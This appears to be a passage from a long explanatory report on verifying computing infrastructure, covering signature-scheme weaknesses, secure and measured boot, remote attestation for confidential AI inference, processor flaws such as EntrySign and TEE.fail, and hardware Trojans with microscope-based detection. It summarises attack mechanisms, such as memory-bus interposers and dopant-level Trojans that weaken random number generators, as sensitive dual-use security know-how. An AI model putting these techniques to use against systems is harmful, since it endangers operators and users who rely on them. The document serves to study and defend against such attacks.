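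One was a programming flaw in Sigstore, whose software accepted a special public key in the Ed25519 signature scheme for which one 64-byte signature is valid for every file. An attacker with one stolen identity token could get a ten-minute certificate for this key and a timestamp for the signature. The attacker could then attach the signature to new files indefinitely, and each would appear to have been signed during those ten minutes. Chainguard found the flaw with an AI-based testing tool and reported it on 22 November. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day, and the details became public on 3 December.

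The other disclosure is potentially more serious because it concerns the mathematics behind signatures. A signature scheme relies on a calculation that is easy to do but far too slow to reverse. For RSA, an older scheme, reversing it means factoring a very large number. Ed25519 and P-256, another common scheme, rely on a different problem, involving elliptic curves. Anyone who could solve the relevant problem quickly could work out a private key from the public one and sign malicious software in the owner's name, with a signature indistinguishable from a real one.

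On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. US agencies had already said on 2 December that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The next day, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to them.

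Outsiders have tried to infer which schemes are affected from an advisory the National Security Agency (NSA) published on 2 December. It tells operators of national security systems to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, and for the family of schemes that includes Ed25519, but it still allows RSA. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit curves such as P-256 and Ed25519 are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The computer scientist Steven Bellovin reads the advisory similarly in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), but stresses that the actual risk is unknown. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred P-384 and RSA. The advisory might have listed them even if nobody had found a new attack.

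Google plans that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will reject website certificates that depend on a certificate authority's P-256 key, but still accept individual websites' P-256 keys. Hurst argues in *Where else does P-256 live?* (2026) that this points to an expensive attack, worth using only on the most valuable keys. That is plausible, but it is a guess about Google's reasoning.

If 256-bit curves are weak, the most attractive targets in code signing are keys that last for years and authenticate many files, such as those of certificate authorities, Linux distributions and device makers. A key that a release job uses only once is much less useful to an attacker. Someone who worked it out a month later would also need evidence that the forged signature was made during the ten minutes when the key was valid.

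The announcements are not evidence that anyone has forged a software signature or that existing signed packages are malicious. They also do not affect a direct comparison between two rebuilt files, which needs no private key. The attacks of 2026 suggest that exposed tokens and unsafe build jobs are the more pressing problem for a project deciding what to fix first.

Replacing the signature schemes will take time. *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that MITRE, a research organisation, found that products already supported post-quantum key exchange, which protects connections, but that support for signatures lagged. One reason is size. A P-256 signature takes 64 bytes, while one from the middle version of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, takes 3,309. Denis (2026) writes in *Minisign 2 is here* that no scheme can simply replace Ed25519 in a small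 file-signing tool, because most alternatives are slow or have large keys or signatures.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an AI-discovered attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system relied on.

Valsorda points out that signatures become safe only when the verifier no longer trusts any vulnerable key. Until then, an attacker who can break the old scheme can forge a signature that the user's software will accept, even if each release also carries a stronger one. Removing that trust from a package manager means updating the software on every user's machine, and for some devices it means changing a key that the manufacturer built into the hardware.

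## Firmware, secure boot and remote attestation

A customer can't use a valid file signature to check which files a rented server has loaded. A program on the server can report this, but the report's accuracy depends on the layers beneath the program. Remote attestation partly solves this problem by having the hardware sign a report of what the machine started. The reliability of the signed report still depends on the code that runs before and beneath the operating system.

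### The computers inside a server

On AMD's EPYC server processors, the first code runs on the AMD Secure Processor, a separate core on the same chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes the boot sequence. The core runs the BootROM, which AMD fixes in the chip during manufacture and can't change afterwards. The BootROM loads a second program from a flash memory chip on the mainboard and checks its signature. That program loads the code that sets up the memory and other hardware. The main cores can then run the boot firmware (the BIOS or UEFI), which loads the operating system.

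Microcode, which sits inside a processor's main cores, breaks complicated instructions into simpler steps that the circuits can carry out. Manufacturers correct mistakes in it by issuing patches. *CustomProcessingUnit* (2023) reports that they keep the details confidential and encrypt the patches, so outsiders can't audit them. Someone who has read every machine instruction in a program therefore still relies on microcode that only the processor's maker has read.

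Most servers also have a management controller, a small computer with its own network connection. Administrators use it to restart or repair a server remotely, even when the main processor is off. It can usually rewrite the flash chip that holds the boot firmware, and Shen and Qin used theirs to do so. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove an intruder from the controller. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, controller software that many server makers use, which let an attacker take control without a password. By June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed the flaw as one that attackers were exploiting.

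GPUs run their own firmware. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), NVIDIA fuses keys into the H100 chip at manufacture, and the GPU checks its firmware's signature when it starts.

### Refusing code and recording code

In secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next one and refuses to run it if the signature is invalid. This protection is only as reliable as the keys and the signed programs. In 2023, the BlackLotus malware got past secure boot on fully updated Windows computers by using an old Microsoft boot program that had a known flaw and a still-valid signature. In 2024, the security company Binarly found hundreds of device models whose makers had shipped a test key, labelled "DO NOT TRUST", as the master key. Many servers skip part of the check. AMD lets a mainboard maker lock a processor to firmware that the maker has signed, but Shen and Qin report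 that the vast majority leave this feature unconfigured.

Measured boot doesn't refuse anything. Each stage hashes the next one before starting it and sends the hash to a protected register, often in a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module. Software can't write a value of its choice into the register. It can only ask the chip to extend it by this rule:

new = H(old ‖ H(component))

Here H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The register starts at a fixed value, M₀, when the computer is switched on. With three components, the record grows like this:

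| Step | Who measures | Component | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Built-in start-up code | Boot firmware, F | M₁ = H(M₀ ‖ H(F)) |
| 2 | Boot firmware | Boot loader, L | M₂ = H(M₁ ‖ H(L)) |
| 3 | Boot loader | Operating system kernel, K | M₃ = H(M₂ ‖ H(K)) |

The computer also keeps an ordinary list of the three hashes. Anyone with the list can redo the calculation and see whether it ends at M₃.

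Suppose an attacker has replaced the boot loader with a malicious one, L\*. The firmware hashes L\* before running it, so the register holds H(M₁ ‖ H(L\*)) instead of M₂. L\* then controls the machine and can extend the register as often as it likes, but it can't take its own entry out. To get back to M₂, it would need some value *x* for which

H( H(M₁ ‖ H(L\*)) ‖ *x* ) = M₂

With a good 256-bit hash function, finding an input that produces a given register value by trial would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Editing the list of boot measurements doesn't help an attacker, because the edited list would no longer produce the value in the register.

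However, the register receives only the hashes that software sends it, not the components themselves. If the built-in start-up code is malicious, it can load malicious firmware and send in H(F), the hash of the clean version. That firmware can then load L\* and send in H(L). The register still ends at exactly M₃, even though the record is false from the first line. Makers therefore put the first measuring code in the chip itself, where software can't replace it. This relies on the same presumption about hardware as Arbaugh and Farber's induction.

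### Asking a distant machine what it runs

A record inside the server is no use to a customer elsewhere unless it can travel without anyone altering it. On an AMD server, where the Secure Processor measures a customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares the physical one), remote attestation works like this:

1. The customer sends a challenge, a random number that nobody has used before.
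2. The virtual machine passes the challenge to the Secure Processor, along with the public key it will use for its connection to the customer. The Secure Processor puts both into a report, with a hash of the virtual machine's initial memory, its settings and the firmware versions, and signs the report with a private key that belongs to that one chip.
3. The customer checks the signature, using a certificate in which AMD confirms that the key belongs to a genuine AMD processor.
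4. The customer compares the hash and the versions with the expected values. If they match, the customer opens an encrypted connection to the key in the report and sends the data.

The fresh number stops an attacker from replaying an old report. The public key makes it harder to forward a genuine report from another machine, because the attacker wouldn't have the matching private key.

A customer who takes the expected values from the vendor is trusting the vendor's word about what the software does. If the build is reproducible, the customer can instead rebuild the virtual machine's image from source and calculate the hash independently.

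A match also covers only what the designers chose to measure at startup. If an attacker later breaks in through a bug in the approved software, the report still matches. Shen and Qin cite work by Takekoshi and colleagues on the tables a host provides to describe a virtual machine's hardware. The launch measurement omits these tables, and a malicious host could use them to run its own code in the virtual machine's kernel.

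### Confidential computing for AI

Attestation would be of limited use to the insurance firm from the first section if the cloud company could read or change the running virtual machine's memory. A trusted execution environment prevents this by isolating a computation from the machine's owner. The main server versions are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which protect a whole virtual machine, and Intel's older SGX, which protects part of a program. The processor encrypts the protected memory with keys that the cloud company's software never has.

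A language model runs mostly on GPUs, so the protection has to extend to them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Blackwell hardware encrypts the link between processor and GPU and the links among GPUs. The customer gets one report from the processor and another from the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the checks succeed. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that this protection slows a Llama model with 8 billion weights by under 7% and one with 70 billion hardly at all.

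*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes an AI service that links the processor's attestation report to a particular model. The software image that the processor measures includes the hashes of the approved model files and the program that checks the GPU's report. A start-up program compares the downloaded weights with those hashes before vLLM may load them. A customer who has verified the processor's report can therefore rely on the checks of the weights and the GPU, provided that the start-up programs work as intended.

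Users of the best-known models mostly can't request attested answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in September that Google and Amazon rent out the necessary hardware but don't offer attested answers through their model services, and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document confidential inference. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic has published a technical approach, and describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in a TDX virtual machine under a public list of approved versions. The two accounts of Anthropic are compatible because a company can publish a design without selling a service based on it.

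### A public log of permitted software

Apple built Private Cloud Compute to run AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the aim is that only the user can access the data. With ordinary attestation, users would have to trust Apple's choice of expected values. Apple could approve an extra version of the software that kept a copy of every request, or use such a version for one person only.

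In the announcement that Willison (2024) quotes, Apple says it publishes the software image of every production build and records it in an append-only log, from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The user's device sends data only to a server that can attest to running software in the log. A version that spied on users would therefore have to appear in the log before any device would send it data. Researchers could then download it, analyze it and keep a copy as evidence.

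This is considerably better than a promise, though the log doesn't ensure that anyone examines the images. Apple also writes the iPhone software that does the checking and makes the chips that sign the reports. Apple relies on an auditor for part of what this leaves unverified. Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) concerns the system that provisions these servers and covers the year to April 2026.

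In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* reported that Apple had paid one of Sentry's researchers $150,000 for finding a flaw in Private Cloud Compute. The flaw was a path traversal, which lets a request reach files outside the folder it should stay in. Attestation can't detect this kind of flaw in approved software, because the flawed program's hash is the one the customer expects.

In June 2026, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, confirmed that the company's new frontier model would run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud (Richmond, 2026, *Apple Will Run Advanced AI Model on Nvidia GPUs via Google Cloud*). Users who send requests to that model depend on NVIDIA's hardware and the physical security of Google's data centres as well as on Apple.

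### When the processor accepts forged code

Everything above assumes that the processor runs only its maker's microcode. In September 2024, Google researchers told AMD that its processors would also accept microcode the researchers had written, a flaw they named EntrySign.

An AMD processor accepts a microcode patch if AMD's signature matches a hash of the patch. This is safe only if nobody can make a second patch with the same hash. AMD calculated the hash with CMAC, a function designed for another purpose, which prevents such forgeries only by people who don't know its secret key. Every processor has to contain the key, so anyone who extracted it from one chip could attack all the chips that shared it. According to the researchers' explanation, quoted in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), the key was an example printed in a NIST publication, and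 AMD used it from its first Zen processors until at least the fourth generation.

An attacker needs administrator rights on the machine to exploit the flaw. This makes it less alarming on a home computer, where an administrator can already do almost anything, but confidential computing hardware is supposed to keep the administrator out. AMD rated the flaw as high severity and acknowledged that it could compromise the confidentiality and integrity of a protected virtual machine.

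AMD gave its customers a fix in December 2024, and the two companies announced the flaw in February 2025. In April, AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected products. A year later, Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) still warned administrators that an operating system update can't fully fix the flaw. The complete fix requires new boot firmware from each machine's manufacturer. A customer can at least check the attestation report to see whether a server has the fix, and refuse to use one that doesn't.

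That refusal works only if a server with old firmware can't pass itself off as updated. AMD prevents this with another chain of hashes. Each chip has a secret root number, R, and firmware versions run from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the signing key for version *v* comes from hashing R repeatedly, 255 − *v* times. Version 10 gets the result of 245 hashes and version 11 the result of 244. Someone who breaks into version 10 can hash its number once more to get version 9's, but can't sign as version 11 without reversing the hash function.

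Shen and Qin obtained R itself from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using only software. Anyone who has R can calculate the signing key for every version, and so forge a valid report for any firmware. They told AMD about this part of the attack in April 2026. AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* dates the fix to 2021 and states that the attack's first step fails on later firmware.

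The reply is adequate for a company that owns its servers and keeps them updated, but not for a customer renting one. The operator can reinstall the old firmware because the BootROM has no protection against this, and the chain of keys was meant to make such a rollback visible. Updating the firmware afterwards doesn't change R. A cautious customer could refuse all attestation reports from Milan processors. Shen and Qin did not demonstrate the attack on newer generations.

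### Attacks on the memory bus

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that need physical access. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot that lets the attacker watch or redirect the traffic between them.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory type | Protection broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Cheap parts sold online | DDR4 | Intel SGX |
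| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) bought their setup second-hand and assembled it with tweezers and a soldering iron. Their paper, *TEE.fail*, notes that earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, so the low price was a surprise.

The processors encrypt the memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext under the same key. Someone watching the memory traffic can recognise repetitions and infer secrets from them without breaking the encryption. Intel's earlier SGX processors for PCs avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 MB. Intel gave up the stronger method to protect up to a terabyte on servers. Battering RAM exploits the same weakness by redirecting protected addresses to locations the attacker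 controls.

In the most serious result, Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. With the key, they could sign reports for unprotected software running on any computer. They also passed the GPU check while running a chatbot's software unprotected, by presenting an NVIDIA report from a different machine as their own. They didn't have to break the GPU, because the customer, relying on the forged processor report, already trusted the software that combined the two reports.

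Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. That is an obstacle for an intruder but not for the server's owner. The owner of one server can also endanger people who never use it, because a customer who accepts an attestation report from any genuine Intel chip may be dealing with an attacker who has a single compromised chip at home.

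The chipmakers replied that they had never promised protection against this. Intel (2025) called such attacks out of scope and declined to register a vulnerability for the first two, though it recommended an extra integrity feature on newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel took the same position on DDR5 memory in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD plans no fix either, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption, so the weakness will remain for the life of these processors.

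The companies' documents support their position, but many customers had bought the technology so they would not have to trust whoever runs the machine. Chuang and colleagues tested several blockchain services that let strangers contribute servers from anywhere, provided the servers passed attestation. The attack removes the basis of these services' design.

Responses from 2026 try to establish where a machine is. Each processor has a unique identifier that its maker's certificates confirm. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for the identifier of every processor in its guarded buildings. A customer then checks that the chip in the attestation report is one the organisation has certified. This check adds about five milliseconds. A forger with a key from a chip at home fails it, because the maker's certificate ties that key to an identifier the organisation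 has not certified. Intel has introduced a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors. Through the Proof of Cloud Alliance, several organisations jointly maintain a public register of chips and their locations.

These schemes would stop the attacker who has a server at home, but they require the customer to trust a data centre's guards and staff. Removing the need for that trust was part of the hardware's purpose. Someone also has to remove a processor from the list when the organisation sells it.

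### Which adversaries attestation covers

Attestation is strongest against a remote attacker who has replaced the operating system or a program before it starts, because the replacement changes the hash and the attacker can't sign a false report without the chip's key. Attestation is weaker against an attacker who breaks into approved software while it runs.

It also protects against a curious operator, meaning a cloud company or one of its administrators who controls the host's software but leaves the hardware alone. This protection depends on the processor having no exploitable flaws, and researchers keep finding them. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) leaked encryption keys and passwords from virtual machines under SEV-SNP. Together with EntrySign and the Milan attack, this suggests that the protection is a serious obstacle but not a guarantee, and that it needs regular updates.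 Customers should require recent firmware versions, which they can check in the attestation report.

The protection on current Intel and AMD processors does not stop an attacker who can open the server, and the attack costs less than $1,000. For a large cloud company, the remaining threats are an insider with access to the machine room, or a government that can order the company to let its technicians in.

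Remote attestation also cannot check the chip's maker. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA issue the certificates that show which keys belong to real chips. A maker could certify a key that exists only in a file on its own computers, and reports signed with that key would pass every check. An intruder who stole or calculated the maker's certificate key could do the same. Intel signs its attestation reports with P-256, while AMD's chips use P-384. The NSA's advisory of December 2026 tells operators to look for curves other than P-384 and P-521, so Intel's signatures are more exposed than AMD's if the advisory reflects a new attack. A maker, or a factory working for it, could also alter the circuits that take the measurements, and no signed report from the altered chip would reveal the change.

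## Whether a finished chip can be checked against its design

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit, made in design or manufacture. Finding one requires examining the chip or testing how it behaves. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) noted that nobody had yet reported one in practice, so most of the evidence comes from Trojans that researchers designed themselves.

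### From design files to the customer

Chip designers such as NVIDIA and AMD send their finished plans to a foundry, a contract manufacturer such as TSMC. Many parties handle a chip along the way:

| Stage | Who does the work | What a dishonest party could do |
|---|---|---|
| Logic design | The chip company's engineers | Write a backdoor into the description of the circuit |
| Licensed blocks | Firms such as Arm, which sell ready-made designs for parts of a chip | Hide an extra function in a block |
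| Design software | Firms such as Synopsys and Cadence | Make the software add circuits, much as Thompson's compiler added code |
| Layout | The chip company or a contractor | Add or swap logic gates, knowing what each one does |
| Manufacture | The foundry and its suppliers | Change the layout file, the masks that print it, or the chemical treatment of the silicon |
| Packaging and testing | The foundry or another contractor | Put a different chip in the package, or add one |
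| Delivery | Shippers, distributors and server makers | Swap the chip, or add a part to the circuit board |

The layout is a file that lists the position of every shape on the chip. Up to this stage the design is data, so engineers can hash it, sign it, prove properties of it, or rerun the design software to see whether it produces the same layout. These checks can't be applied to the silicon that the foundry makes from the file.

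A customer can't check a chip by rebuilding it and comparing hashes, as Debian's users can with a package. Two untampered chips from the same masks differ slightly at the atomic scale and in their electrical properties, so there is no exact value to compare. A second foundry would use its own process and library of logic gates, so its version would have a different layout. Making that version would also be expensive. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) cites a forecast that a production line for the smallest transistors would cost $20 billion by 2020.

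To check a finished chip against its design, an inspector has to measure it and decide whether each difference from the layout is normal variation. The alternative is to run tests, but a hardware Trojan can be built to pass them.

### Changing the silicon but not the shapes

A transistor is a tiny switch whose behaviour depends on dopants, impurities that the foundry adds to the silicon. One type of dopant supplies extra electrons and the other leaves a shortage of them. Becker and colleagues swapped the types in a few transistors so that parts of the circuit always gave the same output. According to the abstract of their paper, *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, all the wiring layers still look legitimate.

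They applied this to a random number generator derived from the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use such generators to make secret keys. The slides by Becker (2013) show its last stage, which holds two random 128-bit numbers, *k* and *c*. It encrypts *c* with the cipher AES, using *k* as the key, and then adds one to *c* for the next output:

output = AES*ₖ*(*c*)

The Trojan fixes all of *k* and all but *n* bits of *c* at values the attacker knows, which leaves only 2*ⁿ* possibilities to try. If *n* is 32, a computer that tests a billion per second can try them all in about four seconds. With 128 unknown bits, it would need roughly 10²² years.

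In an experiment, researchers altered a design of the random number generator used in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors*, they said the altered generator passed both its built-in self-test and NIST's statistical tests for random numbers. The self-test compares only a short checksum with a stored value, and an attacker can search in advance for constants that produce the right checksum. The output still looks random because AES scrambles even a simple count. The researchers had no evidence of tampering in Intel's own chips.

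A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, showed that the change can be seen with an electron microscope. They removed a chip's upper layers and scanned it. The microscope's beam charges the exposed contacts, which appear brighter or darker depending on the dopant beneath them. Engineers already used this effect to find manufacturing faults. The team tested a chip it had made on the same principle as Becker's Trojan, rather than a copy of the Trojan itself, but the same physics should apply to both.

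This shows that such a Trojan can be seen, but looking for one still takes a lot of work. In the 2015 journal version, Sugawara and colleagues estimated that one AES circuit of about 15,000 gates would take 77 images. A whole processor has many thousands of times as many gates, and the images have to be good enough to judge every contact.

### A trigger made from stored charge

Yang and colleagues added a part instead of changing existing ones. Their Trojan, A2, gives an ordinary program the privileges of the operating system. They built it into an open-source processor and had the chip manufactured, because no simulator could handle the whole attack.

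The trigger is a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Each time a chosen wire switches between 0 and 1, a little charge flows into the capacitor and then slowly leaks out. Ordinary programs rarely switch that wire, so the capacitor stays nearly empty. The attacker's program switches it many times rapidly. When the capacitor fills, the circuit flips the bit that records whether the running program has special privileges.

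A counter built from ordinary digital logic could do the same job, but the team's version needed 91 gates. The analogue trigger fits into a single gate, and A2 takes up less than 0.08% of the chip. The trigger worked in all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25 °C to 100 °C, and five ordinary benchmark programs never set it off. Its power use was far below the processor's normal fluctuations, so it defeats the common defence of looking for unexpected power consumption.

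The attacker in this scenario works at the foundry and has only the layout, without labels showing what each wire does. Yang and colleagues found the privilege bit in an unlabelled version of the circuit by simulating programs that made the bit change at known moments. But they had designed the chip, so this is weaker evidence that an outsider could do the same.

The two Trojans have opposite weaknesses. Yang and colleagues note that a dopant change can only alter existing circuits, which makes an elaborate trigger hard to add and the result easier to detect in testing. A2 has a good trigger, but it puts a gate where the layout shows empty space, so an inspection under a microscope would probably find it.

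### Comparing chips with their layouts

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues measured how well a finished chip can be checked against its design with a microscope. They used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, where a smaller number means smaller features. Moos had designed the chips for his doctorate, so the team had the layouts.

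Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, so one of them, Moos, changed the layout files instead. Each chip then differed from its file in the same way that a tampered chip would differ from an untampered one. Moos made ten changes per chip at random positions, and the colleagues who searched for them didn't know what or where they were.

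Digital chips consist largely of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each do one logical operation. Four of the ten changes simulated an added cell, where the layout showed only filler. The other six simulated one cell replaced by another. The search went as follows:

1. The team milled and etched away the silicon on the back of the chip, down to the layer that contains the cells.
2. An electron microscope took thousands of overlapping pictures, which software joined into one.
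3. The software lined the picture up with the layout and cut out each cell.
4. Where the layout showed filler, it looked for vias, the metal connections that appear as bright dots in a working cell. It compared every other cell with a reference picture of the same type.

| Process | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
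| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The search found 37 of the 40 changes, hidden among 3.4 million cells. It raised 517 false alarms, few enough for a person to check each one. Dust and debris caused some of these and affected 161 cells. The software itself took only two to five hours per chip.

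These are good results, but the process destroys the chip, so a buyer can only inspect a sample and use the rest. If the attacker altered the masks, every chip made from them has the Trojan, so inspecting one may be enough. If someone swapped one chip in a thousand during delivery, a buyer who inspects ten at random has about a 1% chance of picking a swapped one.

The comparison also relies on the layout being free of malicious changes. Puschner and colleagues assume that tampering happens during manufacturing or transport. A backdoor in a licensed block would be in both the layout and the chip, so the two would match. Rebuilding a program has the same limitation when its source code is malicious.

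### Cells that look the same and do the opposite

The three misses at 28 nm could have come from blurry images or from the cells themselves. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reexamined the published images to find out which. For each type of cell, they combined up to 50 images, which removed most of the noise, and recorded where the vias were. They then compared all pairs of cells with the same width but different functions.

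Five pairs of cells had identical via patterns at 28 nm, as did one pair at 40 nm and one at 90 nm. The closest pair at 65 nm differed only slightly. Nearly all the closest pairs at 28 nm and 90 nm were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it. Sharper images of the vias can't distinguish cells whose vias are in the same places.

With the new method, Dorschel and colleagues found every replaced cell in the original test, including the three that Puschner's team had missed. False alarms fell to 91 at 28 nm but rose to more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where bright spots in the pictures resembled vias. The perfect score may not hold against a real attacker, because Moos placed his changes at random, while an attacker who knew about the identical pairs would use them.

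To show the danger, the researchers swapped two cells in the 28 nm layout of a small open-source processor and three in the 65 nm layout, without moving any wires. Each altered processor treated every program as if it had the highest privileges. The researchers did not manufacture these chips. Because this simple Trojan is always on, a test that tried a forbidden operation would expose it. Adding a secret trigger would take many more swaps.

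A designer can fix this by telling the layout software not to use the nine cell types in the five identical pairs at 28 nm. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it wouldn't look like any cell in the original design. In the researchers' test, excluding the cells added 0.013% to the chip's area and 0.022% to its power use. The fix has to be made before manufacture, so it can't help the owner of an existing chip.

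### How far this is from an AI chip

NVIDIA's H100, introduced in 2022, measures 814 square millimetres and is made with a process that TSMC calls 4N. Puschner and colleagues took 36 hours to examine 0.96 square millimetres of their 28 nm chip, whose process dates from about 2011. At that rate, one microscope would need almost three and a half years for an H100, and the smaller features would require higher magnification. Buying more microscopes would shorten the work, but it is harder to know whether the images would be clear enough.

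Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink. They base this on a single 28 nm library, in which the average similarity between cells was 0.5, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older libraries. The trend is plausible, but nobody has published a comparable test on a chip like the H100.

Most work on newer processes has been done on computers rather than on finished chips. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes a contest in which four teams with 23 designers tried to make 7 nm layouts that an attacker couldn't exploit. Three specialists then tried to insert Trojans. Even the best layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses. The contest tested ways to prevent Trojans before manufacture, so it doesn't show how easily an inspector would find one afterwards.

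### Looking through the back of a working chip

The hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang wants users to be able to inspect the exact chip they rely on. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) objects that other methods either destroy the chip or require handing it to strangers. For example, X-rays from a particle accelerator can map a chip without damaging it, but the owner then has to trust the courier who brings it back.

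Huang's method relies on silicon becoming transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of around 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres. Ordinary digital cameras can detect some of this light once the filter that blocks it is removed. He shines an infrared lamp at the back of a chip already soldered to its board and photographs the reflection from the lowest metal layer. This works only for packages that leave the back of the silicon exposed, which are common in phones.

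The pictures show details down to about one micrometre. A logic gate at 28 nm is about 0.8 micrometres tall, so single gates are too small to make out. The pictures show how many memory blocks a chip has and how large they are, but they can't reveal a change in dopants or two swapped cells.

Huang therefore combines the pictures with self-tests. A Trojan needs extra circuits to fake the right answers to a self-test, and a well-designed test can force those circuits to be large enough to show up in the pictures. He roughly estimates that at 28 nm the test would need to track only a few extra bits, but he has not tried this against a real Trojan.

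He has since designed a chip for this kind of inspection, the Baochip-1x. According to *Our Campaign Has Launched!* (2026), TSMC makes it on a 22 nm process, and most of the design of its computing logic is public. In *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, 2026), he considers how much extra memory an attacker could hide in it. Without inspection, an attacker could hide several kilobytes behind a secret code that software would practically never guess. He thinks infrared pictures would limit this to a few dozen bytes at most, and even that would require somebody at the foundry to redesign a memory block, which he admits he can't rule out.

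A user who has the design can learn a lot from such a picture. A user of a closed chip can compare it only with pictures of other copies. Some of the newest manufacturing processes also run power wiring across the back of the chip, which would block the light.

### Dividing the work between factories

Split manufacturing is meant to keep the foundry from knowing what it is making. An advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest, finest wiring. A second factory, which the customer trusts, adds the upper wiring. This wiring is coarser, so the trusted factory can be older and cheaper. An attacker at the advanced foundry sees a large number of gates but not all the connections between them, and so has trouble telling which one holds the privilege bit.

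An attacker can often guess the missing connections because layout software puts gates close together if a wire has to join them. Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri used this in *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (2013) to recover 96% of the hidden connections in their test circuits. Designers can place gates less predictably, but this makes the chip somewhat slower and larger. Yang and colleagues also warn that split manufacturing may not stop A2, since an accomplice in the design team could supply what the layout conceals.

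A different defence keeps the whole chip at one foundry and protects the wires an attacker is most likely to target. *T-TER* (2019) proposes surrounding them with guard wires, so that an attacker couldn't connect a circuit like A2 without visibly or measurably disturbing the guard wires.

### Processors older than their purpose

Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser considered a case where two hostile parties must trust the same machine. Under a disarmament treaty, an inspector may want to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead, while its owner has to keep the design secret. A device could measure the radiation and show only "yes" or "no". The inspector would worry that the owner had rigged the device to accept a fake, and the owner would worry that the inspector had rigged it to leak the measurements.

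*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019) describes a prototype built around the 6502, a 1975 processor that powered the Apple II home computer. Its designers could not have known that anybody would use it to inspect warheads decades later, so they had no reason to plant a backdoor for that purpose. Wheeler's advice to test a compiler with a much older one rests on the same reasoning.

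The 6502 processor is simple enough to check. It has a few thousand transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100, and the 6502's are large enough to see with an ordinary microscope. Enthusiasts have photographed the whole chip and simulated it transistor by transistor. Being able to check the chip helps against the main remaining danger, that someone tampers with an old chip today or sells a modern imitation. The two sides can also buy many chips from unrelated sellers and take apart a random sample.

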